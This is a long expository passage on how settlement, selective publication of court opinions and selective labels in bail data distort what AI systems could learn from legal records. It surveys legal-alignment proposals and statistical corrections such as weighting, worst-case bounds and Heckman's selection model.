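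Juries found the defendant guilty as charged in 82% of the settled cases and 37% of those that the prosecutor took to trial. In cases that prosecutors dropped without a settlement, juries found 74% of defendants innocent. The cases that went to trial therefore excluded many of the clearest cases of guilt, which had settled, and many of the clearest cases of innocence, which prosecutors had dropped.

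These percentages come from only 60 settled, 123 litigated and 57 dropped cases. More than half of the cases known to have settled have no recorded verdict, and jurors may sometimes have taken a settlement as a sign of guilt. Klerman argues that the difference remains large under the most plausible assumptions about the missing verdicts. He also finds that the results fit more than one theory. One is that defendants had more at stake, because those convicted paid heavy fines to the king, while a successful prosecutor received no money. Another is that defendants probably knew better than the prosecutor whether they were guilty. Both explanations could also apply to the malpractice claims.

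In the New York statements, by contrast, settlements and court awards were similar. The average settlement was $89,168, and the average court award, counting defeats as zero, was $92,534. The amounts were distributed in much the same way once each award was multiplied by the plaintiffs' 29% chance of winning. In *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018), Helland, Klerman and Lee offer a model that would produce this result. Both sides agree on the plaintiff's chance of winning but misjudge the damages, and their errors and legal costs grow in proportion to the amount at stake. Negotiations over a $10,000 claim are then as likely to fail as negotiations over a $1 million claim, so the cases that reach court are a random sample of disputes.

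The New York result is the best evidence that settlement can do little harm to a record, but it concerns the value of claims, not their strength. A 90% chance of winning $10,000 and a 10% chance of winning $90,000 are both worth $9,000 on average. If parties settled all the strong small claims and fought all the weak large ones, the averages could match even though the conduct behind the claims was very different. Helland and colleagues also show that more flexible versions of the older models fit the same data. For example, parties might settle large claims more often while defendants bargain the payments down. Leandra Lederman found that tax disputes with more at stake were more likely to go to trial, so the New York result may not extend to other courts.

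### What a system can learn from tried cases

Under Priest and Klein's model, tried cases help to locate the line between permitted and forbidden conduct but give little information about how far ordinary conduct lies from it. For example, two towns might both have a speed limit of 30, with most drivers in disputes going about 20 in one town and about 40 in the other. If the parties can estimate speeds accurately, the tried cases in both towns involve speeds near 30, and plaintiffs win about half of them. A system that learned from the speeds and verdicts could place the limit near 30 in either town but could not tell the towns apart. If it treated the tried cases as a representative sample of all driving, it would infer that people in both towns drive at about the limit and exceed it half the time.

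The system needs the facts of each case as well as the verdict to locate the line. If a town lowers its speed limit to 25, plaintiffs will still win about half of the trials once drivers and their lawyers have adjusted, so a table of wins and losses would not reveal the change. The change would appear in the speeds in the tried cases, which would now be close to 25.

A driver who was going 31 and one who was going 60 are both liable, and the second will almost always settle. Even a detailed record of verdicts therefore gives a value learner little basis for judging how much worse people consider the higher speed. Settlement amounts might help, since they depend on both sides' expectations, but they also depend on how severe the injury was, and the parties usually keep them confidential.

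Tried cases can also fail to show where the legal line is. If defendants have more at stake or know more about their own conduct, they may settle nearly every claim they could lose. Most of the recorded conduct is then on the permitted side, and the system learns only that the line is somewhere beyond it. The parties' temperament may also matter more than the facts in determining which cases go to trial. Eisenberg and Farber, in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997), assumed that individuals vary more than companies in how willing they are to litigate. In over 200,000 federal civil cases, they found that lawsuits by individuals went to trial more often and succeeded less often than lawsuits by companies. A claim that goes to trial because the plaintiff is stubborn may be far from the line.

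Verdicts near the line can also be wrong, although Priest and Klein's model assumes they never are. Patients lost 57% of the malpractice trials in which reviewers found a medical error. Studdert and Mello (2007), in *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"*, found that outcomes of all kinds were more likely to conflict with the reviewers' judgment when the reviewers considered the question of error a close call. The reviewers may have been mistaken in some of these cases, and a medical error is not quite the same as legal negligence. But if close cases are the ones that reach trial, a system that learns from verdicts learns from the cases whose labels are least reliable. Random mistakes would mostly make its estimate of the line less precise, while a consistent tendency to side with doctors would shift the estimate.

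A developer cannot tell from verdicts and settlement rates alone which of these situations applies. Gelbach (2016) proved that a version of Priest and Klein's model in which stakes and costs vary from case to case can reproduce the pattern of outcomes of any other litigation model. To tell the models apart, a developer needs outside evidence about the settled cases, such as the physicians' reviews or the medieval verdicts. Even that evidence covers only people who made a claim. Studdert and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the great majority of patients injured by negligence never sue, so even clearly negligent conduct can be missing from both the insurers' files and the courts'.

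## Published court opinions as a source of values for AI

Even when a judge decides a dispute, the only record may be a line in a court register. Case law, the decisions that judges explain in writing, is therefore a small part of what courts do. Some legal scholars and computer scientists nevertheless see it as a good source of values for AI. A full opinion records the facts of a dispute, the outcome and the reasons for it, much like a labeled training example, and it has the authority of a public institution.

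### What the proposals would take from case law

Nay (2022), in *Law Informs Code*, proposed using law as a knowledge base of what a society values. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey the field that has grown up around such ideas. Legal alignment, as they define it, means designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. They argue that law made through public, accountable institutions has a legitimacy that a company's own rules for its models lack. The survey describes three pathways, each of which makes a different use of case law:

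- *Legal rules as content.* A system obeys the law that would bind a person in its place. An AI agent building a website, for example, would check the license on each picture. Case law shows how courts have applied a rule to particular facts.
- *Legal methods as a guide to reasoning.* Suppose a system has instructions to "respect privacy" and a user asks it to unmask an anonymous account. It would look for similar precedents and consider the purpose of the instruction. Opinions are worked examples of this kind of reasoning.
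- *Legal concepts as a blueprint.* Designers borrow structures such as agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. An assistant that can make payments would stay within its authority and ask when unsure. Case law contains disputes over where such authority ends.

Training data for language models already includes large collections of case law. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could add more, repeat the cases already included, draw on case law when they write a model's principles, or let a system search it before acting.

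Supporters of learning values from law say that real disputes test legal rules, so the law becomes more complete as precedents accumulate. They also value the duty of many legal decision-makers to give reasons. Both features can mislead a system that learns values from court opinions. Rules that develop through disputes become most detailed where people disagree, and the reasons a judge publishes may not be the ones that decided the case.

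*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares precedent to training data. A judge looks for patterns in earlier decisions and extends them to a new case, and a language model does something similar with its training text. Caputo wants to use cases to make vague principles more definite. A model given examples of people accepting an internet service for adults but rejecting it for minors learns more about what they consider fair than it could from the word "fair" alone. Caputo also suggests training a classifier on past cases and their outcomes, then using it to check whether a judge's new decision fits the trend.

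This approach, called case-based alignment, began with Feng, Chen and colleagues' *Case Repositories* (2023). Their cases are questions someone might ask a chatbot. They collected 33 legal questions, many from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice, and looked for ones in which many values, sometimes conflicting, could affect what counts as an appropriate answer. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what legal strategy the company needs.

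Twenty legal experts then discussed five styles of answer, ranging from a warning about prohibited content to specific advice. They named facts that would change which style they considered appropriate, such as whether children play the game. GPT-4 wrote new versions of the questions that varied those facts. In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and harmful each answer is, and correct any new questions that make no sense.

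The first step is designed to favor contested questions. Later steps can restore some easy ones, since changing the players from children to adults may make a hard question simple. But Feng and colleagues suggest that a case may make a weak precedent if people don't care much about the outcome. Dropping such cases would remove the questions people are indifferent to, while keeping settled questions on which they have firm views. A system trained on the remaining cases could easily overestimate how much people care about small choices. Yahoo's song ratings have a similar gap because listeners seldom rated songs they felt neutral about.

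### From a filed case to a published opinion

In *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990), Siegelman and Donohue counted how many of the employment discrimination cases filed in Chicago's federal district court from July 1972 through 1986 had an opinion in LEXIS, a commercial database of legal decisions. Of 4,310 cases, 867 (20%) had one.

This count is generous because LEXIS includes many opinions that printed collections leave out. A system would learn almost nothing from some of them. In one from 1979, a judge ruled for the defendants in a single paragraph without mentioning what they had allegedly done.

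Siegelman and Donohue used earlier research to estimate where cases drop out before publication. Of every 100 cases filed, judges decide 40 to 60, write a decision in about 35, and submit 12 to 22 of those decisions for publication. LEXIS publishes nearly everything it receives. Settlements and abandoned claims therefore remove about half of the cases, and judges' choices about what to write and submit remove most of the rest.

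Those choices tend to leave out routine decisions. Theodore Eisenberg and Stewart Schwab, whose research Siegelman and Donohue cite, say the general criterion for publication is whether a case is noteworthy "rather than routine or obvious". Judges may not apply this criterion consistently. Susan Olson interviewed lawyers in Minnesota and found no relationship between whether they thought a case raised broader legal issues and whether it led to a published opinion, though only 11 of her 90 civil rights cases led to one.

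In his studies of libel cases, Marc Franklin found that trial judges were more likely to publish a ruling that ended a case, such as a dismissal, than one that let it continue. If judges do the same in other areas of law, published rulings make plaintiffs' claims look weaker than judges found them.

Publication rates vary widely by location. In samples from seven federal districts, 30% of discrimination cases in New York led to a published opinion, compared with under 6% in Dallas, Atlanta and New Orleans. Among all civil cases in those districts, New York had 22% of the closed cases but 38.5% of the opinions. A model trained on the opinions would learn disproportionately from New York's judges.

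The filter also changed over time. In Chicago, 6% of the discrimination cases filed in 1974 left an opinion, compared with 27% of those filed in 1986. The share may be quite different today, so the 20% figure is best taken as evidence that the filter can exclude most cases. In a collection covering several decades, a change in what judges published can be mistaken for a change in their values.

### How published cases differ from the rest

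A system could still learn a good deal from the fifth of cases with published opinions if they resembled the rest. To check whether they did, Siegelman and Donohue read the court files of 114 randomly chosen cases with published opinions and 105 without. The last column of the table estimates the figures for all filed cases by combining the two samples, with the published one weighted at 20%.

| | Published opinion | No published opinion | All filed cases (estimate) |
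|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 35% | 68% | 61% |
| Certified as a class action | 13% | 2% | 4% |
| Appealed | 20% | 2% | 6% |
| Age discrimination claimed | 25% | 7% | 10% |
| Race discrimination claimed | 48% | 64% | 61% |
| Sex discrimination claimed | 32% | 34% | 34% |
| Dispute over a firing | 62% | 75% | 73% |
| Average award per plaintiff | $47,907 | $12,375 | – |

The published cases were larger and more complicated than the unpublished ones, with files more than twice as thick, and they involved newer law. Siegelman and Donohue describe the age discrimination statute as complex, novel and still evolving, which gave judges more to write about. Judging by the samples, about half of all age claims left a published opinion, compared with about one in six race claims. A system that treated the opinions as a fair sample of workers' complaints would make age discrimination look two and a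 half times as common as it was.

Some of these figures come from very few cases. Only seven of the unpublished cases involved age, and the average awards come from 15 published and 18 unpublished cases. The difference in settlement is much more reliable. It also fits the settlement models, since complicated cases leave the two sides more room to disagree.

The samples were too small to show whether plaintiffs' success affects publication. Among cases that one side won, plaintiffs won 9 of 70 published cases (13%) and 1 of 30 unpublished cases (3%). One more win among the unpublished cases would have doubled the unpublished rate. Siegelman and Donohue expected win rates to be closer to 50% in published cases, and the difference is in that direction but is not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

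The filter hardly affected some features. Sex discrimination cases were about equally common in both samples, as were disputes over seniority and working conditions. An analyst studying only those shares could have used the published opinions without much harm, but would have needed the unpublished files to confirm that.

An AI system that learns from published court opinions might wrongly treat them as representative of all cases, as some scholars have. Paul Burstein concluded from appeals court decisions that women often act collectively against discrimination and win more than half of their cases. Siegelman and Donohue checked this against a sample of 1,106 discrimination cases from seven cities. Most of these cases had no published opinion. Of the 356 that alleged sex discrimination, only 16% had more than one plaintiff. Plaintiffs in discrimination cases of all kinds won closer to 20%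 of the time than 50%. Group lawsuits are more likely to reach an appeal, so they make up a much larger share of the decisions Burstein read than of the cases women file.

Opinions can also exaggerate the importance of new legal ideas. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a job requirement that looks neutral can be discriminatory if it disqualifies a disproportionate number of Black applicants. Discrimination lawsuits later surged, but claims based on this idea fell from 8.7% of the sampled cases in 1972–73 to 3.7% in 1986–87. Nearly all the growth came from workers who sued over being fired, although some observers attributed it to landmark rulings like *Griggs*.

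Siegelman and Donohue support using published opinions to study precedent and judicial rhetoric, but they object to generalizing from opinions to all cases or to society. The same distinction helps in judging legal alignment. Missing cases do little harm to a system that only needs to know what the law requires, because it can learn the rule in *Griggs* from one opinion, however rare such claims are. They do more harm to a system that uses opinions to estimate how people usually treat each other, or which wrongs matter most to them. If Caputo's classifier learned only from published cases, it would judge routine decisions by a pattern found in unusually complicated ones.

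The federal courts keep a register of all filed cases, so a developer could correct part of the distortion by giving more weight to opinions from courts and years with low publication rates. That would not correct the share of age claims, because before 1989 the register did not list the statute behind each claim, and Siegelman and Donohue had to open the files to find it. Even a complete register would not contain the facts and arguments of the unpublished cases, and the unpublished age claims may differ from the published ones. Reading a random sample of files would be slow but more informative.

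### What judges say moved them

Unlike a table of verdicts, court opinions give reasons. To test whether those reasons match what influences judges, Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide an appeal. They adapted the appeal from a real war crimes case at an international tribunal and wrote briefs that focused on one easily understood legal issue.

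Each judge saw one of four versions of the materials. The lower court's decision either agreed or conflicted with a weak precedent, and the defendant was either more or less sympathetic, a legally irrelevant difference. Law professors predicted that the precedent would have the larger effect.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions. The share of judges who upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, or about seven judges if 16 judges heard each defendant's case. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal considerations and policy, and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

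A system that learned from these reasons would give weight to the precedent, though it had no visible effect on the decisions, and would ignore the large effect of who the defendant was. The experiment revealed this by having different judges decide the same appeal with different defendants. In real courts, no two cases differ only in the defendant, so even a system that also studied outcomes would have trouble separating sympathy from other influences.

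The judges' reasons alone don't show why they left the defendant out. They may have been unaware of his influence, like the people in Polanyi's experiments who named the wrong syllables, or they may have known that they shouldn't admit it in an opinion. Sympathy is a tacit ground in either case. The precedent's lack of effect is harder to interpret, because Spamann and Klöhn deliberately made the precedent weak, and a judge can reasonably discuss a weak precedent but give it little weight.

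Later experiments complicate the result. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 91 students at elite American law schools and report that the students, unlike the judges, followed the law rather than their sympathies. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that, like the students, it was strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy.

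One possible explanation is that students and language models both learn law largely from what judges write, so both learn to decide cases the way opinions say judges do. The experiments don't test this explanation. Companies also train their models to follow instructions and avoid bias, which could have the same effect. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

The sympathy effect may also be specific to that appeal. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They varied the applicable law, whether it took the form of a precise rule or a broad standard, and how sympathetic the parties were. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered and at best weak evidence that the law did. Together, the two experiments are fairly good evidence that legal rules explain less of judges' behavior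 than their written opinions suggest, but poor evidence that sympathy explains the rest.

Whether the omission does harm depends on what the system is supposed to learn. If sympathy for a defendant is a bias that judges would disown, their written reasons are a better guide than their decisions. If the sympathy reflects something people value, such as mercy, a system that learns only from the reasons will miss it. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, lean toward the second view, concluding that AI should support human judges and not replace them entirely because human judgment has a value of its own. Researchers cannot tell from the written reasons which view is right, since judges who acted from mercy and judges who acted from bias could have written the same opinions.

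### Whether other parts of the law fill the gap

A defender of legal alignment can reply that easy cases do not need a record. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1958 that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly applies to cars, but people could argue about bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Disputes tend to arise in the penumbra, so on this view court opinions cover the cases that a rule's wording does not settle, and the other cases can be decided from the wording alone.

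When a rule concerns familiar things, a language model doesn't need precedent for obvious cases, such as classifying a car as a vehicle. Court opinions alone might even mislead it, because a model trained only on lawsuits over bicycles and toys could learn to treat the meaning of "vehicle" as uncertain even for cars.

The answer is weaker for broad standards such as "reasonable care", since the words give little guidance on how far apart cars should be on a wet road. Hart himself wrote in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that plain cases are the familiar ones that recur and about which people agree. People show that agreement mostly in routine decisions, which rarely lead to an opinion. A system therefore has to learn the plain cases from other evidence, such as ordinary text or people's answers to direct questions.

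Even a plain case can depend on a rule's purpose. Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, asked whether the ban on vehicles would apply if local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but few would think the rule was meant to keep it out.

Caputo describes a related difficulty for case-based alignment. Any two cases are alike in countless ways, and the cases alone don't show which similarities matter. A model could in principle learn this from examples, but it might need examples of almost every possible situation, which Caputo considers impractical. Caputo proposes combining cases with principles that members of the public choose. A model would generate applications of each principle, and people would judge whether each application fits and explain why.

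Caputo intends this mainly to explore the edges of a principle, but developers could also ask about plain cases. People would probably answer these quickly and agree with each other, so collecting the answers would take little effort. The method would supply some of the routine judgments that courts never record, though only for situations that a person thought of or a model generated.

Statutes can also supply rules that published opinions leave out, because a legislature can state a rule without waiting for a lawsuit. In the discrimination cases, the Equal Pay Act figured in 7 of the 105 without published opinions but only 1 of the 114 with them, probably because its law was old and settled. A system given only the opinions might barely learn that employers must pay men and women equally for equal work, but the statute states this rule explicitly.

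Statutes can also supply some of the weights that verdicts lack. A schedule of fines that rise with speed, for example, shows that lawmakers consider driving at 60 in a 30 zone much worse than driving at 31. But statutes are selective too, because legislatures mostly act on problems that somebody has brought to their attention.

A statute is also a poor guide to how strictly people want it applied. Kolt and colleagues point out that lawmakers generally expect only partial enforcement. They warn that a self-driving car that obeyed every traffic law could disrupt practices that the public and lawmakers tacitly accept, such as speeding in a medical emergency. An officer who lets a driver go in such an emergency makes a value judgment, but no court will write an opinion on it. A system trained on the statute and the published cases would learn the rule and some of the punishments, but would have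 few examples of breaches that everyone agreed to overlook.

Kolt and colleagues consider law only a lower bound. They acknowledge that it does not address many important moral questions and includes only a small part of what a community values. They think obeying the law is necessary but not sufficient for an AI system to be safe and ethical, and that developers should combine legal alignment with other methods.

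A developer who wants an AI agent to avoid fraud and theft can largely rely on statutes and leading cases to teach it the prohibitions, so it matters little that most fraud claims settle. The agent could still make errors where courts define the limit case by case and most published cases fall on one side of it.

The law is also sometimes unsafe to rely on as a lower bound, according to Kolt and colleagues. A well-aligned system should refuse to comply with laws that support slavery or genocide, and strict compliance with other laws can also be unjust. To recognize these exceptions, the system needs values that it did not learn from the law.

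The lower-bound argument does not support Nay's more ambitious idea of law as a knowledge base of what a society values. A host who reads a guest's diary may break no law, and a friend who never returns a borrowed ladder is unlikely to be sued. Even if courts published every opinion they wrote, those opinions would contain almost nothing about either kind of behavior.

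## Bail hearings and outcomes that were never observed

American judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail a defendant or release them until trial. Few of these decisions lead to a published opinion, but courts commonly record the charge, the defendant's criminal history and the judge's choice. A system can therefore learn from many more bail decisions than it could from published opinions alone. However, courts can observe what defendants go on to do only if they are released, so the data don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released.

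The records also omit some of the reasons for the decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The researchers fitted decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions, to each magistrate's rulings. In about 18% of the cases, none of the best trees matched the magistrate's decision. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these cases and traced each mismatch to an error on a form, information from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate knew but the data lacked. In two family assault cases with the same legal classification, the magistrate released only one defendant because the other's attack was more severe.

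The study also excluded many routine releases. Manchanda and colleagues kept 22,361 of their initial 531,921 cases. They dropped, among other cases, those in which officials had already found the defendant eligible for release and the magistrate agreed without a hearing. In the remaining cases, magistrates granted only 17.5% of defendants a personal bond, which lets them go without paying first. A system that treated these hearings as typical would overestimate how harsh the magistrates are.

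### The selective labels problem

Let X stand for the recorded facts about a defendant and Y for whether the defendant would miss court if released. A system that advises judges needs P(Y | X), the chance of a missed court date among all defendants with those facts. The data give only P(Y | X, released), the chance among those whom a judge released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because a human decision determines which cases get a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that a model trained on the labeled cases estimates a different quantity from the one its users need.

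Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the data. At the hearings, the judge learns that 60 of them have relatives who will bring them to court. She releases those 60, and 6 of them miss court. She jails the other 40, of whom 20 would have missed court. The recorded rate of missed court dates is 10%, but the true rate for the whole group is 26%. If a system learned the 10% figure and judges released everyone on its advice, 26 people would miss court.

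The error gets worse if the data count a jailed defendant's appearance in court as good behavior. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) uses 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania, in which only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, typically because of something extreme such as escape or death. A model trained on these labels without correction learns to predict that the defendants judges trusted least are the most likely to appear in court. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes the same flaw in some medical data, which count untested patients as healthy.

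### Comparing lenient and strict judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to examine whether an algorithm could decide better than judges which defendants to jail. Whenever the algorithm would have released a defendant whom a judge had jailed, the data contained no outcome to check that decision against.

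The researchers' solution relied on two facts about the courts. Cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more defendants than others do. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of every 100, and 14 miss court. Because assignment is random, the two judges see a similar mix of people. The researchers can give the algorithm the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released and have it pick the 10 riskiest to jail. If 8 of those 10 missed court, jailing them would leave 80 released defendants, of whom 10 missed court, 4 fewer than under the strict judge at the same release rate. This comparison needs only observed outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 90 defendants.

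This procedure, called contraction, can test only the effect of jailing more people than lenient judges do, not the effect of releasing people whom even those judges jail.

In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The second figure in particular depends on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, since jailing fewer people means releasing some of them. The simplest method is to assume that jailed defendants have the same risk as released defendants with the same recorded facts. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, warns that this fails if judges also jail people because of facts outside the data. Comparing lenient and strict judges helps to check such estimates, but it provides no outcomes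 for people whom every judge would jail.

The results also come from judges who worked under older rules. According to *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, New York passed a law in 2019, later partly rolled back, that required judges to release defendants charged with almost any misdemeanor or nonviolent felony. A law like this changes which outcomes are recorded, and it can supply some of the missing ones because courts then observe outcomes for kinds of defendants whom judges used to jail.

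### Aims that the data do not contain

A judge may prevent fewer missed court dates than an algorithm even if she predicts them well, because she may have other aims. Suppose she releases a single mother with a 30% risk of missing court and jails a man with a 20% risk. This is a mistake if she cares only about attendance, but it may be what she intended if she also wants to keep young children with their mother. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias, since the algorithm's score leaves out something the judge cares about.

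The problem can cause a value learner to confuse judges' values with their prediction errors. If it assumes judges care only about court attendance, it will treat mercy as bad prediction. It will treat bad predictions as values if it assumes, as in inverse reinforcement learning, that judges predict perfectly. For example, it might conclude that judges want to protect a group of defendants whose risk they underestimate.

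Kleinberg and colleagues tested two possible omitted aims. Judges might care more about violent crime than about other offenses, or might accept more crime to avoid racial inequity. But the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities, so neither aim seems to explain why the judges did worse. *Man and machine* adds that the law gave these judges a narrow set of risks to consider, which leaves less room for other aims. That argument is weaker, because judges may not confine themselves to those risks. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, the defendant's character appeared to influence judges although it was legally irrelevant.

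Rambachan (2022) proved in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that nobody can separate aims from mistakes without further assumptions. Any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate prediction if every recorded characteristic might matter to the judge for its own sake, or if the missing outcomes could take any value.

Rambachan therefore assumed that some characteristics, such as race, might affect what a judge wants, while others, such as past failures to appear, matter only as evidence of risk. Because cases were randomly assigned, it was possible to calculate limits on how often jailed defendants would have missed court if released. A judge fails the test by releasing one group of defendants and jailing another of the same race, even though the released group missed court more often than the upper limit for the jailed group. At least 20% of New York City judges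 failed. They responded too little to the difference between very low and very high risks.

The 20% is a minimum, so the other judges may also have made mistakes that the test could not detect. But the result depends on the assumption about judges' aims, which would be false for a judge who jails people for past failures to appear because she thinks they deserve it. Rambachan also points out that Kleinberg and colleagues compared the algorithm with all judges together, which assumes that the judges share the same aims and have equally good private information.

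Even a perfect prediction would not show how to weigh a missed court date against time in jail. Rambachan estimated that replacing judges with an algorithm only where they made systematic mistakes would do at least as well as the existing system. Replacing them in every case could do better or worse, depending on the weights given to those two harms.

Judges may also respond to something that they have not identified and that is not labeled in the data. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a model to predict judges' jailing decisions from the defendant's mug shot alone. The photo accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. Age, sex, race and skin color explained little of this effect.

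To find out what the model had detected, the researchers altered photos to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail and asked people to describe the differences. People named grooming and the heaviness of the face. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the quarter with the heaviest faces 7 points less often than the quarter with the lightest. By comparison, jailing rates for violent and nonviolent arrests differed by 4.8 points. Even people who worked in public defense and legal aid had not known about either pattern.

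These are plausible examples of tacit grounds, although Ludwig and Mullainathan did not show that the features caused the judges' decisions. In a separate experiment, members of the public playing the role of judge chose to jail people more often when the researchers had altered the photos to make those people look less groomed. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively consider the face's influence an error. A system that had the photos and assumed that judges act on their values would learn to favor tidy defendants.

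### Weighting the cases that were recorded

A gap is easier to correct when the analyst knows how likely each kind of case is to leave a record. Inverse probability weighting can then restore the right proportions by counting each recorded case as 1/p cases, where p is its chance of being recorded. In the earlier example of 1,000 promises, routine ones had a 1% chance of being recorded and contested ones a 90% chance, so each recorded routine promise counts as 100 and each recorded contested one as about 1.11.

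| | Records | Broken promises in the record | Weight | Weighted promises | Weighted broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Contested | 90 | 45 | 1.11 | 100 | 50 |
| All | 99 | 45 | | 1,000 | 50 |

The weighted rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%, which is correct. The unweighted record gave 45%. The correction works because people are equally likely to record broken and kept promises of the same kind. If they recorded broken contested promises more often than kept ones, the weighted rate would still be too high.

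Large weights also make the estimate unstable. Suppose people broke one of the 900 routine promises, so the true rate was 5.1%. That promise would probably go unrecorded. But if it were one of the nine routine promises in the record, it would count as 100 broken promises, and the estimate would jump to 15%.

The method fails if nobody records routine promises. The record then contains only the 90 contested promises, and weighting them gives 50 broken out of 100, or 50%. No weight can correct this, because 1/0 is undefined and there are no routine records to multiply. The method requires every kind of case to have some chance of being recorded, a condition statisticians call positivity. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that bail data often violate it. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release.

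Weighting also doesn't correct for facts that only the judge knew. In the example of 100 defendants who look identical in the data, each of the 60 who were released gets the same weight, 1/0.6. The 6 who missed court count as 10 and the 60 count as 100, so the estimate remains 10% when the true rate is 26%. Weighting changes how much each kind of released defendant counts, but not the observed rate within each kind. This may be why Steging and Zbiegień found that weighting barely changed their models' predictions compared with leaving out cases whose outcome reflected detention.

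Where positivity fails, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from the experts' decisions. If judges would nearly always jail a certain kind of defendant, the method labels such defendants as high risk, and it uses observed outcomes for the rest. This idea suits value learning because decisions become routine when people agree on them.

The method can also recover some omitted payoffs. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), a later study of a child abuse hotline, examined a risk model that predicted whether a child would be removed from home. The model missed some cases that call workers treated as high risk, perhaps because a family can need help without needing to be separated. Training the model on decisions where the workers appeared to agree made it more precise on these cases. But experts can agree because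 they share a bias, and the data alone can't show whether they do.

### Worst-case bounds

If the analyst doesn't know how the filter works, they may have to report a range. In the promise example, people broke 45 of the 99 recorded promises, and the other 901 of the 1,000 went unrecorded. The true rate of broken promises is therefore between 4.5% (45 of 1,000), if people kept all the unrecorded promises, and 94.6% (946 of 1,000), if they broke them all.

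The width of this range, 90.1 percentage points, is the share of promises that went unrecorded, and calculating it requires no assumption about why they are missing. The true rate of 5% is close to the lower end, but the analyst cannot tell this from the records. If we also assume that unrecorded promises are broken no more often than recorded ones, the upper limit falls to about 45%. That assumption seems reasonable for promises, since people tend to write about the broken ones, but it has to come from knowledge about the filter.

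Worst-case bounds are more useful for bail than for promises or lawsuits, because judges release many of the defendants they see. In Ludwig and Mullainathan's data, judges jailed roughly 23% of defendants, so the range for the overall misconduct rate would be about 23 percentage points wide. The comparable range for New York injury claims covered almost every possible rate.

Steging and Zbiegień suggest labeling detained defendants in two extreme ways, as if all of them would have come to court and as if none would have, and using the results as bounds. Their predictions changed more with the choice among five ways of handling these cases than with the choice among three types of model. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise derives only bounds where judges may have acted on unrecorded facts. Its exact results require that outcomes be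 missing at random and that every kind of case have some chance of being labeled.

### Heckman's selection model

In *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979), the economist James Heckman proposed a way to get a single estimate even when data are missing not at random. His model has one equation for whether a case enters the data and another for its outcome. Each equation includes an error term for influences that nobody measured, and the two errors may be correlated. A newspaper, for example, may be more likely to report an unusually cruel wrong, even if the data don't record cruelty.

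If the two errors together follow a normal distribution, the average outcome among recorded cases is

true average + ρσλ

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors, σ is the spread of the outcome's error, and λ depends only on the chance of being recorded. λ is about 0.2 when that chance is 90% and about 1.75 when it is 10%. As the chance approaches 100%, λ approaches zero and the bias disappears. An analyst estimates each case's chance of being recorded, calculates λ from it, and includes λ as an extra variable when estimating the outcome.

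Suppose two newspapers cover towns where people behave alike. One reports 90% of the wrongs it hears about and the other reports 10%, and both prefer the worst ones. Readers score how blameworthy each reported wrong is, and the scores average 4.4 for the first newspaper and 7.5 for the second. When these averages are plotted against λ, the straight line through them has a slope of 2. Its value where λ is zero, 4.0, is the model's estimate of the average blameworthiness of all wrongs, reported or not.

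The estimate assumes that the newspapers differ in what they report but not in the wrongs people commit, and that both equations have the right form. If nothing affects recording without also affecting the outcome, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the errors. That shape matters in any case, because λ is calculated from the normal curve. If a few wrongs are far worse than a normal curve allows, the line will give the wrong average, and two newspapers are not enough to reveal the mistake. Outcomes with only two possible values, such as whether a defendant came to court, need a variant of the model with similar assumptions.

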